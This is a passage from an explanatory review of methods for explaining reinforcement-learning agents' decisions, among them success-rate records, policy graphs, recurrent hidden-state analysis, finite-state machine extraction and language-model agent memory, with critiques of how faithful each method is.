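Following the effect across rounds clearly helps with the two robots, but a correlation of about 0.2 is weak. Some of the disagreement may come from noise in the retraining results. Including the changes in later data made no difference for the robots but appeared to help in FrozenLake, although the uncertainty there is large (standard errors of about 0.16 for the first two estimates and 0.04 for the third). Liu and colleagues note that FrozenLake used a learning rate 50 times higher, and they do not establish when changes in later data become important.

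The estimates take much less computation than retraining. One backward pass through the saved updates scores every record in a window of several rounds. Based on published running times, this adds 36% to 83% to normal training time, depending on the environment. The retraining test for one robot repeated a two-round training run 3,200 times for each random seed. Deshmukh and colleagues' method falls in between, needing eight to ten extra training runs, but it can identify only groups of trajectories.

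So far, the estimates that need less computation cover only a small part of an agent's history. Liu and colleagues' main experiments used windows of at most five rounds, while full training took between 50 and 500. These experiments also measured influence on expected reward, not on a chosen action. The results therefore don't show that anyone can trace a trained agent's decision to an experience from early in its training.

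Another option is to save the full log and replay it exactly with something removed. *D'BEAST* (2026) does this for self-driving agents, to find which penalized experiences led to a trained policy's decisions. It can remove either a whole update or only the penalty, the same two options that gave totals of 1.9 and 1.81 in the arrow game. Exact replay avoids the errors of a gradient estimate. But because the log is fixed, the replayed agent learns from the same later experiences as the original, including any it would have avoided or never reached without the penalty.

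## Explanations from records kept beside the policy

Tracing a decision to particular experiences takes retraining, replay or a long series of gradient estimates. It is much easier to count how often each action came before a success and give that rate as the reason for choosing that action. These counts are a parallel record that the agent doesn't use to choose actions, unlike its memory in projective simulation.

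### Counting successes

Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew (2019), in *Memory-Based Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this method for agents that learn to reach a goal. The program lists every state and action in the current run and keeps two tables of counts. Whenever the agent takes action a in state s, the program adds 1 to the total T_t(s, a). If the run ends at the goal, the program goes back through the list and adds 1 to the success count T_s(s, a) for each entry. The probability of success is then

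P_s(s, a) = T_s(s, a) / T_t(s, a)

For example, suppose a robot starts in a room with two doors and makes five runs.

| Run | Doors taken from the first room | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Goal |
| 2 | Right | Failure |
| 3 | Left, then back and right | Goal |
| 4 | Left | Failure |
| 5 | Left | Goal |

The robot took the left door four times, three of them in successful runs, so that door's success rate is 75%. It took the right door twice, once in a successful run, so that door's rate is 50%. A template turns the result into a sentence. In Cruz's slides, *Explainable Robotics Systems in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, a robot that moves between rooms explains, "I chose to go left because that has a 87.6% probability" of success.

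In run 3, the left door gets credit for a success that the robot reached through the right door. As with glow in projective simulation, the count records that an action came before a success, whether or not the action contributed to it. The program also clears its list before each new run, so you can't tell from the counts which runs produced them.

The rate covers all of training, including when the agent was still exploring. This made a large difference in a later experiment by Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario*. A spaceship on a 10 × 10 grid had to escape from an area with black holes, collect a shield and then enter a wormhole. The researchers trained the agent and kept counts separately for each task. In one square, the agent could explain that it went down because this gave it a 60% chance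 of escaping, compared with 25% for going left. But two moves down from that square always lead out of the area, so the same choice would succeed every time once the agent stopped exploring. The rate was only 60% because the agent made many random moves during training, some of which took it from the next square into a black hole.

To explain the whole mission, Muñoz and colleagues averaged the success rates for the three tasks. This average isn't the probability of completing the mission. If an agent had an independent 50% chance of completing each task, the average would be 50%, but it would complete all three only 12.5% of the time. The averaged table also has one entry for each position and move, whether or not the ship has the shield. Entering the wormhole completes the mission if the ship has the shield and destroys the ship if it doesn't, so a single entry can't be right in both cases.

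### Estimating the rate without counts

Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, developed two alternatives that need less memory. The first learns the probability of success in a second table, alongside the agent's Q-values. After each action, it updates the entry by

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α[φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

where α is the learning rate, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and φ is 1 if the agent has just completed the task and 0 otherwise. The Q-values still choose the actions.

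This estimate gives more weight to recent results. Suppose an action always ends the run, its entry starts at 0 and α is 0.3. After two successes followed by a failure, the entry has moved to 0.30, then 0.51, then 0.36, while the count gives 0.67. As training continues, the starting value matters less and the emphasis on recent results becomes an advantage, because failures from early exploration have less influence.

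The second alternative, called introspection, calculates the probability directly from the Q-value. If the only reward, R, comes at the goal and every step of delay multiplies its value by γ, then an action n steps from the goal has a Q-value of about Rγⁿ. Leaving aside an adjustment for random movements, the formula is

P̂ = ½ log₁₀(Q/R) + 1

with results below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearest limit. With γ = 0.9, as in the experiments, each step from the goal lowers the result by about 2.3 percentage points. An action ten steps from the goal therefore gets 77%, even in a maze where nothing can go wrong. The formula measures distance and calls it a probability. It also fails for negative Q-values when the reward is positive, because they have no logarithm.

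Cruz and colleagues found that both alternatives came close to the counts, as measured by correlation and mean squared error. Introspection agrees partly because they chose the shape of its curve to fit the other two methods. But it is closer to the actual decision than the other methods, because it uses the Q-values that select the action and generally preserves their order. So a sentence comparing two actions will usually state the agent's preference correctly, even if both percentages are wrong.

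In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) showed 228 online participants eight robot actions. Each action came with an explanation based on either a Q-value or a probability of success, and participants rated how useful the explanation was from 0 to 10. Non-experts gave the probability explanations higher and more consistent ratings. They also preferred explanations that compared the chosen action with an alternative.

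In one scenario, some participants read that a robot moved right because this action had a Q-value of 0.621, and others read that the action had an 89.7% probability of reaching the table. The introspection formula converts 0.621 to 89.7% when the reward is 1, so both sentences contained the same information. The higher rating for probabilities therefore suggests that people prefer the wording, not that the explanation is more faithful.

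Another sentence in the study gave a 65.6% probability of success as the reason the robot went east. Cruz's slides show the same rate and Q-value for a move in a small grid, where a different move had a success rate of 73.6%. An agent that chooses by softmax will sometimes take the worse move by chance. With the Q-values on the slide and the softmax setting that Cruz and colleagues used in their room-navigation task, it would do so about 27% of the time. The sentence would then make a random choice look deliberate, and a reader who saw only the 65.6% would have no reason to doubt it.

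### Picking out key decisions

A success rate explains one action at a time, and a long run may contain hundreds. In *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, Blakeman and Mareschal (2022) looked for a way to list only the important actions. Their agent has a neural network that estimates how good each state is and a small memory of individual states, each with its own value. During training, the memory fills mainly with states whose value the network estimates inaccurately.

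The agent's estimate is a weighted average of the two values. The memory's weight, β, is close to 1 when the current state closely matches a stored one and falls towards 0 as the match gets worse. To produce an explanation, the researchers run the trained agent once and record each memory it uses, the value of β and the action taken. For each memory, they keep only the use with the highest β, and they delete it if β is below 0.5, so the memory had at least half the weight in every remaining case. This leaves a short list of situations and actions in order.

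This memory is only partly a record kept beside the policy, because it helps choose the action in agents that act on estimated values. In agents that learn a separate policy, the combined estimate trains the policy but doesn't select the action during the recorded run. Even in the first type, a high β shows that the agent relied on the memory but doesn't show that the memory changed the decision, because the network alone might have led to the same action. The list can also omit a crucial decision if the network could evaluate it easily.

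The researchers tested the lists by giving them to new agents at the start of training. In two grid worlds, the new agents learned the task in about 250 runs, and agents given a random selection of the memories did only slightly worse. In a harder task, where a car must build momentum to climb a hill, the random selection was much less useful, which supports choosing memories by β. Lists from early in an agent's training often limited how well the new agents eventually performed.

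These results show that the lists contain good advice for completing the task, but not that they describe how the first agent made its decisions. Correct directions from any other source might have helped the new agents just as much.

### Policy graphs: explaining an agent from the outside

Unlike the methods above, which record an agent during training or use its internal values, a policy graph needs only observations of what the agent does. Its nodes are simplified descriptions of situations, such as "holding soup, facing the serving counter", and its edges give the observed probability of each action and the situation that follows.

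Earlier policy graphs could describe when an agent tends to take an action, but not what it was trying to achieve. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) added goals, called desires. The person seeking an explanation proposes a desire by naming a set of situations and the action that would fulfil it, such as serving the soup when at the counter. For each situation in the graph, the program then calculates the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire. If this probability reaches a chosen threshold, the program attributes an intention to the agent.

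The explanations are evaluated for interpretability and reliability. Interpretability is the share of time in which the agent has an attributed intention. Reliability is the average probability, according to the graph, that the agent will fulfil that intention.

Suppose an agent spends 20% of its time carrying soup towards the counter and 16% at the counter with the soup. When it is on the way, it reaches the counter 80% of the time, and once there it serves the soup 90% of the time. Its probability of serving is therefore 72% on the way and 90% at the counter.

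| Threshold | Situations with an attributed intention | Interpretability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Carrying soup, at the counter | 36% | 80% |
| 0.8 | At the counter | 16% | 90% |

Raising the threshold makes the explanations more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked, a game in which two agents make and serve soup together. They built each graph from 1,500 games. With a threshold of 0.5, one agent had an attributed intention 77% of the time and fulfilled it with a probability of 91%. In another kitchen, agents that specialized in serving had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time, because they appeared idle for most of it.

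An agent that chose every action at random also had high reliability. In a few situations, which took up less than 0.1% of its time in one kitchen, random moves were likely to fulfil a desire eventually. The graph would correctly predict the result but attribute an intention to an agent that had none. The low interpretability score is a warning that the intentions rarely apply, but it does not show whether they are real.

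A graph can also have a serious fault that barely affects its interpretability and reliability scores. The researchers turned some graphs into policies by choosing actions with the observed probabilities. For one agent, policies made from graphs that left out its partner's position lost about 108 points, the original pair's entire average score. A policy made from a graph that included the position performed about as well as the original. Yet the scores for these graphs differed little.

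Policy graphs helped the researchers find strange behaviour. In one game, the same agent had no attributed intention for about 80 steps, and the recording showed that it was waiting for its partner to pass a plate. Later it stood at the serving counter holding soup and repeatedly tried to interact with an onion. The researchers suggested that it had learned to keep the shared counter clear and had never met this situation before, but this explanation was their own guess, which the observations couldn't confirm.

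They also acknowledge that a graph can't reliably explain why an agent didn't take a different action. If the agent never took that action in that situation, the graph has no record of what would have followed.

### MEASE: episodic memories of teams

Explaining a team's actions is harder because one agent's move may depend on what the others are doing. *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the actions of four simulated tanks in the video game StarCraft II, reducing a 254-step game to 60 time intervals. The paper reports 86.67% overall agreement among users about the quality of the explanations in a simple battle and 83.33% in a longer mission.

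*MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same researchers' newer system, which improves the memory and adds a test of the summaries. The system learns from 1,000 recorded games played by a trained team of agents. Its memory stores who acted, what they did and when, and combines similar events and similar games. In a task where three agents balance a ball on a platform, the system reduced 99,964 events to 3,883 event patterns and 59 patterns of whole games.

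To produce an explanation, the program divides time into intervals and averages the stored events in each. It keeps only actions shared by at least two agents, then merges consecutive repeats. For a tank battle, the resulting plan was to move away from the enemy and spread out, advance, then together attack enemies 1, 4, 2 and 3 in that order.

The researchers tested this plan by making the tanks follow it, in ten sets of 1,000 games. They also tried altered versions.

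| What controlled the tanks | Games won |
|---|---|
| Original trained policy | 93.7% |
| Plan from MEASE | 93.2% |
| Plan with a small change to how the tanks spread out | 88.1% |
| Plan with a larger change to the early movements | 69.9% |
| Plan without spreading out | 19.8% |

Wai and colleagues conclude that the explanations faithfully represent how the trained team coordinates. The results show that the plan works and that spreading out is essential to it. But the trained policy responds to what the tanks observe, while the plan depends only on the time. A fixed timetable can win because the battle has little randomness. If an enemy appeared somewhere unexpected, the policy might change its target, but the plan wouldn't. The alterations were also made to the plan, so they show what the plan needs to win but don't show what the policy uses to decide.

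A stronger test would compare the two in situations that differ from the recorded games. The balancing task would be a good place to start because its objects begin in random positions. The explanations do not yet include information about the situation, which the researchers leave to future work.

In the user study, 31 participants watched ten games, first without explanations and then with them. Median ratings for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction were between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5. The questions included whether the explanation was accurate and whether participants could trust it. Participants could check from the video that the tanks spread out at the stated time, but they could not learn from it why the policy made the tanks do so.

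### An accurate rate and the wrong reason

The same problem can arise even when a record has no errors and the agent is no longer learning. Suppose a warehouse robot can take the left or the right aisle to deliver a parcel. It succeeds 90% of the time on the left and 85% on the right, and the record contains exactly these rates. The robot goes left and says it did so because the left aisle has the higher probability of success.

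The robot's designers gave it 10 points for a delivery. They also gave it 5 points for passing a charging station, which is at the start of the left aisle. Ignoring delays, the values that determine its choice are:

| Situation | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 9 + 5 = 14 | 8.5 | Left |
| Left aisle succeeds only 50% of the time | 5 + 5 = 10 | 8.5 | Left |
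| Charging station moved to the right aisle | 9 | 8.5 + 5 = 13.5 | Right |

The second and third rows assume that the robot has relearned the values after the change. It chooses the side with the charging station. In the first row, left scores 5.5 points higher than right, and the difference in success rates accounts for only 0.5 of those points. A manager who believed the explanation would expect the robot to change aisles if the left one became unreliable, but it would keep going left and fail half its deliveries.

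Cruz and colleagues' design allows for this kind of mismatch. Their record of success can ignore extra rewards, which they present as an advantage because non-experts may find such rewards hard to interpret. Leaving these rewards out simplifies the sentences, but it also removes the information that would reveal the robot's reason.

### What such records are good for

A user may not need to know the reason for an agent's decision. To walk safely past the warehouse robot, a person only needs to know which aisle it will take, and a count of its past choices would predict that well. Parallel records are also often the only option. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that an outside auditor may have no access to an agent's policy or reward function. The auditor can still watch the agent, build a graph and look for behaviour that doesn't fit its supposed goals.

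In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) explicitly make this more limited claim. Their system describes recorded games by features that people understand, such as the number of units of each type in a strategy game. For every pair of features, it estimates how a change in one affects the other while the rest stay the same. It draws an arrow between them if nearly all the estimates have the same sign.

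The researchers tested whether these models could predict the agent's actions in four environments.

| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

CausalXRL was the most accurate in every environment except CartPole, the simplest. The models also helped people predict what would happen next. Eight experienced strategy game players got eight out of eight questions right with the models and four out of eight without. Zhang and colleagues treat this study as exploratory.

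The graphs are meant to be "behaviorally faithful" to the policy in the recorded games, not to recover its internal reasoning. This limit is necessary because some arrows come from the game's rules rather than the agent's strategy. For example, one arrow runs from the number of barracks to the number of light units. Only barracks can produce light units in this game, so the arrow could appear whether the agent built its barracks to attack, to defend or for no particular purpose.

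Zhang and colleagues plan to let experts edit the graph and simulate how the policy would change. For now, editing the graph has no effect on the agent.

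## Reading the memory inside a neural network

Success counts and policy graphs are easy to read, but the agent doesn't use them to choose its actions. A recurrent neural network carries a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. These numbers affect every action, but they are hard to read because none of them has a label.

At step t, the network turns the observation into features f_t, combines them with the previous hidden state, and chooses an action from the result:

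h_t = δ(h_{t−1}, f_t),  a_t = π(h_t)

Training adjusts both functions to increase reward. An agent needs a memory when the current observation leaves out something important, such as a door that a robot saw before it turned around. The hidden state is built to be a memory for choosing actions, but people still have to find out what each number in it stands for and whether that number affects a given action.

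### Drawing 512 numbers over time

*DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) presents a tool for inspecting the hidden state of an agent in ViZDoom, a simulator based on the video game Doom. The agent has to survive for 525 steps. It loses 8 points of health every eight steps, gains 20 from each health pack and loses 30 from each vial of poison. It sees only the 90 degrees in front of it and never sees its own health.

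The tool draws the 512 numbers as rows and the steps as columns, with negative values in blue, positive values in orange and values near zero in grey. Users can reorder the rows, for example to bring up those that behave differently during a chosen interval. They can also overlay facts from the simulator, such as whether a health pack was in view, and look for rows that change at the same time.

One row was usually light orange but turned blue when the agent picked up poison, then gradually faded back. Jaunet and colleagues suggest that this row represents the agent's health, which the agent would have had to infer. In an episode where the agent died, the row did not react to the second-to-last poison vial, which had left the agent's view before the agent hit it. They suggest that the agent had wrongly registered this vial as avoided, so it may have taken the last one on purpose to reach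 a health pack.

The explanation is coherent, but a row that only responded to a vial being visible at close range could show the same pattern, including the missed vial. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could turn the row blue by hand and see whether the agent becomes more careful about poison.

The researchers tested whether a few rows could replace the whole memory by setting all the other rows to zero before each decision. They ran 100 episodes with each version.

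| Rows kept | Steps survived | Health packs | Poison vials |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 504 | 37.6 | 4.3 |
| The 256 most active | 494 | 37.9 | 4.7 |
| 12 identified with the tool | 462 | 34.4 | 4.9 |

With 12 rows the agent survived for 92% of its usual time, though it hesitated, ran in circles and bumped into walls. The paper doesn't include a comparison with 12 random rows, so it is hard to judge how good this result is. The test also treats the rows as a group, so it can't show that any one of them has the right label.

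Three experts then tried the tool on another agent, which had a memory of 128 numbers and had to collect four items in a fixed order. One of the experts had designed this agent and helped design the tool. The three concluded that the agent works on one item at a time, and that it remembers which items it has collected but not where it saw the others.

Their readings of individual rows were less reliable. One expert thought a row recorded that the agent had seen the green armour. After watching other episodes, the expert decided that it recorded whether the agent had seen any armour, and also whether it had collected the green one. Another expert thought two rows showed that the agent had collected the health pack, but they became active four steps before the agent reached it. All three experts found it hard to narrow the memory down to a few rows without losing track of the ones they were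 following.

### From a list of numbers to a finite-state machine

In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) tried to turn the hidden state into a graph. They suspected that many networks use the continuous values in their hidden state to keep track of only a few distinct things. If so, a Moore machine could describe the policy. A Moore machine has a finite set of states, each with a fixed action, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and observation.

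Their method has five steps:

1. Run the trained network and record its hidden states and observation features.
2. Train two small networks to compress these records, one for the hidden states and one for the observations. Each encodes its input in units that can take only the values −1, 0 and 1, then tries to reconstruct the input from that code.
3. Insert both into the original network, so that its memory and observations have to pass through the discrete codes. If this changes the behaviour, train the altered network to match the original's action probabilities.
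4. Run the altered network and list every state, observation, next state and action that occurs. With p distinct states and q distinct observations, this gives a table with p rows and q columns.
5. Minimise the table by merging states that the actions give no reason to keep apart, and observations that have the same effect.

The researchers first tried this on small tasks where they knew the right answer. There are four hidden modes, and the agent has to choose the action that matches the current one. In the Amnesia task, the current observation identifies the mode. In the Blind task, the observations carry no information, but the modes follow a fixed sequence, so the agent has to keep count. Both agents had the same type of network, with a hidden state of eight numbers, and learned to act perfectly.

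The transition table shows the difference. A simplified version has two states and two observations, a red light and a blue light. Each entry gives the next state.

| Current state | Amnesia, red | Amnesia, blue | Blind, red | Blind, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In Amnesia, the light alone determines the next state, and therefore the action. In Blind, the light makes no difference, so minimising merges red and blue into one observation. The real machine for Amnesia had four states and four observations, and the one for Blind had ten states and one observation. Both networks updated their eight numbers at every step, but only the Blind agent needed the information those numbers carried over from earlier steps.

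Koul and colleagues then applied the method to six Atari games. The ranges in the table cover four versions of the discrete codes.

| Game | States before minimising | States after | Original score | Machine's score | What the minimal machine uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 373–383 | 3–4 | 21 | 21 | Current observation only |
| Freeway | 1 | 1 | 21 | 21 | Neither (always moves up) |
| Bowling | 26–49 | 24–33 | 60 | 60 | Memory only |
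| Boxing | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 100 | 97–100 | Both |
| Breakout | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 773 | 377–423 | Both |
| Space Invaders | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | Both |

The Bowling agent performs a fixed series of actions and then repeats a loop, which is hard to notice from watching it play. In Breakout, the machine scores only about half as much as the original because it reproduces the original's behavior badly in some rare situations. For example, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, and the machine never does.

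The machine thus faithfully describes the altered network, which passes its memory through the discrete codes, but only approximates the original network. Someone who wants the graph to be the actual reason for the actions could use the altered network instead, which would perform no worse than the original in Pong but much worse in Breakout.

### When the smallest graph misleads

Koul and Fern later helped to correct this work in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh et al., 2021). The team had found it very difficult to learn more from the minimal machines. Minimising a machine preserves its actions but ignores what its states mean, so a single state in the Pong machine covered frames from clearly different moments of the game.

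A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an agent repeats the same four steps throughout a game.

| State | Action | Observation that follows | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up | a | 2 |
| 2 | Up | b | 3 |
| 3 | Down | c | 4 |
| 4 | Down | d | 1 |

Each state occurs with only one observation, so nothing here suggests that the agent pays attention to the screen. But the table has gaps, for example no entry for state 1 after observation b, and a minimising program can fill them in whatever way gives the smallest machine. It can merge states 1 and 2 into "up" and states 3 and 4 into "down". Observations a and d then always lead to "up", and b and c always lead to "down". The same run now seems to come from an agent with no memory that reacts to what it sees.

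Something similar probably happened in Pong. Before minimising, one of Danesh and colleagues' Pong machines had 383 states, and the next state did not depend on the observation in any of them. After minimising, it had three states, and the next state depended on the observation in all three. In Boxing, the number of states with this dependence rose from zero to 14 in one version and 19 in another.

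Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the full state machine and simplify only its diagram. They replace each unbranched run of states with a single arrow, unroll loops that the agent repeats a fixed number of times, and merge parallel arrows between two states. This leaves the decision points, about which they ask two further questions.

The first is which parts of the image separate one branch from another. They take an example observation for each branch, o₁ and o₂, and divide the difference in the network's response among the pixels, so that the pixels' shares S add up to the whole difference:

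Σᵢ Sᵢ = f(o₁) − f(o₂)

Here f is one of the features that differ between the two observations. The second question is whether the branch matters. To test this, they delete branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and send the agent down the most common branch instead. If the score doesn't fall by more than a set amount, they make the deletion permanent. They call this intervention on the machine functional pruning.

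The Pong machine had one decision point, where the agent entered one of three loops each round. Its choice depended on a slight difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. The most important pixels were around the ball and the tips of the paddles, so a viewer would naturally but wrongly assume that the agent was tracking the ball in order to hit it. When the researchers deleted all but one of the loops, the agent still got the maximum score of 21.

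In all seven Atari games studied (Bowling, Boxing, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders), pruning removed every decision point from the machines without lowering the score. Some machines had many decision points before pruning, including 102 in one version of Space Invaders. The pruned policies are fixed sequences of actions that ignore the screen.

This result depends on the games being deterministic, so that the same actions always have the same effects. It also shows only that the agents did not need the observations. The original Pong agent's choice of loop still depended on the ball. A faithful explanation of that choice would have to mention the ball, but most listeners would draw the wrong conclusion from that explanation.

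Two of three control tasks with some randomness produced small, understandable machines. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the pruned machine had two decision points and kept its perfect score of 500. It pushed left until the pole's velocity crossed a threshold, then switched to pushing right. The machine for Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed arm upwards, also had two decision points with an understandable purpose. In Lunar Lander, pruning removed only 11 of 195 decision points in one version and 19 of 249 in the other. The researchers could tell that distance to the ground usually mattered most, but they could not describe the policy concisely. In Atari games with added randomness, different episodes shared few states, and the machines were not easy to analyse.

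### A knowledge graph read through attention

A network can keep its memory in words instead of unlabelled numbers. *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) describes HEX-RL, an agent that does this while playing text adventure games. At each step, a language model answers questions about the game's latest description, such as "What am I carrying?". The agent adds the answers to a knowledge graph as three-part facts, such as (egg, is, interactable).

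The network reads four parts of this graph through attention. Templates then turn the facts with the highest attention weights into sentences, which form the explanation. In one game, the agent climbs a tree, takes a jewelled egg from a nest and gives the reason "egg is interactable".

The labels are fairly reliable, apart from the language model's mistakes in extracting facts. It is less clear that the highlighted facts produced the action. The network chooses its action from

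v = q + Σᵢ αᵢ g′ᵢ

where g′ᵢ encodes one part of the graph and αᵢ holds the attention weights behind the explanation. The term q combines the whole graph with the text of the latest observation, and the weights in αᵢ don't control it. An action could therefore come mainly from the text while the explanation cites a fact from the graph. The explanation therefore isn't mechanistically faithful in Foutter and colleagues' sense.

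Peng and colleagues asked 40 people to compare these explanations with phrases that another attention mechanism had picked from the game's text. Most preferred the graph-based explanations for confidence, human-likeness and understandability. These ratings are evidence that the explanations are plausible, but the main paper reports no test of whether removing the highlighted facts changed the action.

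HEX-RL also gives longer explanations, such as that the agent took the egg to open it later. It finds these by searching saved games for steps that tend to go together and keeping those that a language model trained on human players' transcripts would predict. This favours reasons that a human player might have had, whether or not anything in the agent's network corresponds to them.

Attention weights can help explain a decision because they are part of the computation, and a fact with a weight near zero can have little effect by that route. Danesh and colleagues object that such explanations ignore how the network computes the weights from the raw observation and the memory. Suppose an agent carrying a lamp attends to the lamp in dark rooms and to the door in lit ones, and goes north only in the dark. The explanation for going north would be "I have a lamp". This would leave out the darkness,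 which made the difference, since the agent has the lamp in lit rooms too.

### Newer machines and what their proofs cover

Researchers still extract finite-state machines, now often to prove something about a policy's performance. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a recurrent network, then build a small controller that imitates it. Because the controller has finitely many states, they can calculate its expected reward exactly, which is generally intractable for the network.

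Their extraction methods treat the network as a black box, as observers do when they build policy graphs from outside. The controller is therefore open to Rudin's objection to imitations when it is used to explain the network. The objection matters less if the controller replaces the network, because the controller's states then select the actions. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction, since its equivalence proofs apply to the extracted controllers and extend to the neural ones only under further conditions.

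In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) argue that in continuous control the hidden state as a whole tracks the gradient of the value function, which is how much the expected outcome would change with a small change in the situation. The hidden state would then record what matters now rather than what happened earlier. They also add a training term that pushes the hidden state towards this gradient, so training helps to make their interpretation true, as with the simulated technician's answer key.

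### What the memory holds and what the policy uses

A recurrent network can hold information about past events in its hidden state without being trained to. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) gave agents a recurrent network with fixed random weights and trained only the parts around it. These agents could recall information over hundreds of steps. They matched fully trained agents on a wide range of tasks and did modestly worse on a few. So finding a trace of a past event in a hidden state doesn't show that training put it there, or that the policy uses it.

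A policy can also use information that it shouldn't. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly each past observation affected an agent's estimate of future reward. Even in games where the current screen shows everything that matters, the first two-thirds of the episode had a significant effect. Noise in a single frame could also alter the agent's choices long afterwards. A faithful explanation of such a choice would have to cite events irrelevant to the task.

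Other memories recover quickly when altered. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) let agents attempt the same maze or game repeatedly without clearing their hidden states. Once an agent had adapted, its hidden state settled into a repeating cycle and soon returned to that cycle after the researchers disturbed it. So if a tester alters such a memory once and sees no lasting change, the policy may still depend on it.

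*MemJev* (2026) tests a finished model without retraining it by clearing its recurrent state and rebuilding it from the last eight frames, stopping the model from recording anything after an initial demonstration, or replacing its state with one from another episode of the same task. The replacement is especially useful because the network could have produced that state itself, so only the content is wrong. A separate version trained without the recurrent memory had a success rate of 38.2%, compared with 57.3% for the model with it. This shows that the memory is valuable, but a model trained without it may have learned to solve the tasks differently.

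### Plans in a Sokoban network

The most detailed reading of a hidden state so far comes from an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) showed that a recurrent agent forms internal plans and that altering these plans can steer the agent. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues read the plans directly from the memory of an agent of the same type.

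The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each laid out like the board with one number per square. The researchers identified 59 of them as path channels. In a "right" channel for boxes, for example, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box right from that square. To test this, they repeatedly erased what chosen channels had carried over from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute the channels' short-term content.

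| Channels erased | Fall in the rate of solved puzzles |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels, chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The second row is the control that the 12-row ViZDoom test lacked. It shows that the number of channels alone doesn't explain the difference.

Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels according to their labels to change the agent's action. This worked 86.3% of the time for the box channels and 53.2% of the time for the channels that hold the agent's own path, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. It worked almost every time for the channels that hold just the next action, but these reveal little about why the agent chose that action.

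The researchers then traced how the network builds a plan, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Using this knowledge, they multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend a path, which let an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level. They found similar channels in four other separately trained networks. In the main network, 21 of the 96 channels have no label because the researchers could find no pattern in them.

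## Language-model agents: stored memories and the agent's own account

Agents built on language models can keep a memory in plain English, unlike a hidden state, whose numbers researchers have to interpret. For example, before one such agent looked up the size of a shrimp, a program gave it stored advice to use domain-specific terms in its search queries. Anyone can read the advice and see that the agent searched for specific terms, but it is much harder to tell whether the agent did so because of the advice.

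### Learning with fixed weights

The weights of a language model usually stay fixed after training, so an agent built on one would start each task with no record of earlier ones. To let the agent learn from experience, developers add an external memory, a store of text outside the model. After each task, the agent writes down what might be useful later. Before the next task, a program retrieves the entries that look relevant and adds them to the model's input. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these systems, lists four basic operations on such a memory: write, read, update and delete.

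The policy then has the form π(a | o, m), where o is the observation and m is the retrieved text. π stays the same, but the agent can act differently in the same situation if m changes.

Some memories hold raw trajectories, and others hold summaries and rules that a language model has distilled from them. Raw trajectories preserve the evidence but are long and full of irrelevant detail. The summaries and rules are shorter and apply to more tasks, but their accuracy depends on the model that wrote them.

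To find relevant entries, most systems convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They retrieve the entries whose embeddings are closest to the new task's. Yang and colleagues point out that similar text isn't always relevant, and that an answer may depend on something the question doesn't mention. In a graph, the search can start from a matching entry and follow edges to others. A hypergraph can also keep groups of more than two together, such as three drugs that cause a side effect only in combination.

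### How far a decision can be traced

Yang and colleagues write that when a program retrieves entries by following explicit rules or edges, each retrieval decision is "traceable". They also see graph memory as a foundation for explainable behaviour. But the work they list as still to be done includes systems that track where memories came from and interactive displays for exploring them.

A joint statement from a November 2026 summit in Crete takes a similar position. In Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues (2026), *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management*, the summit's panel argues that memory in a model's parameters is not explainable, whereas symbolic memory is. The statement would attach a source and a time to every item in memory. It describes the agent's choice of action as

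a = π(o, recall(M, o))

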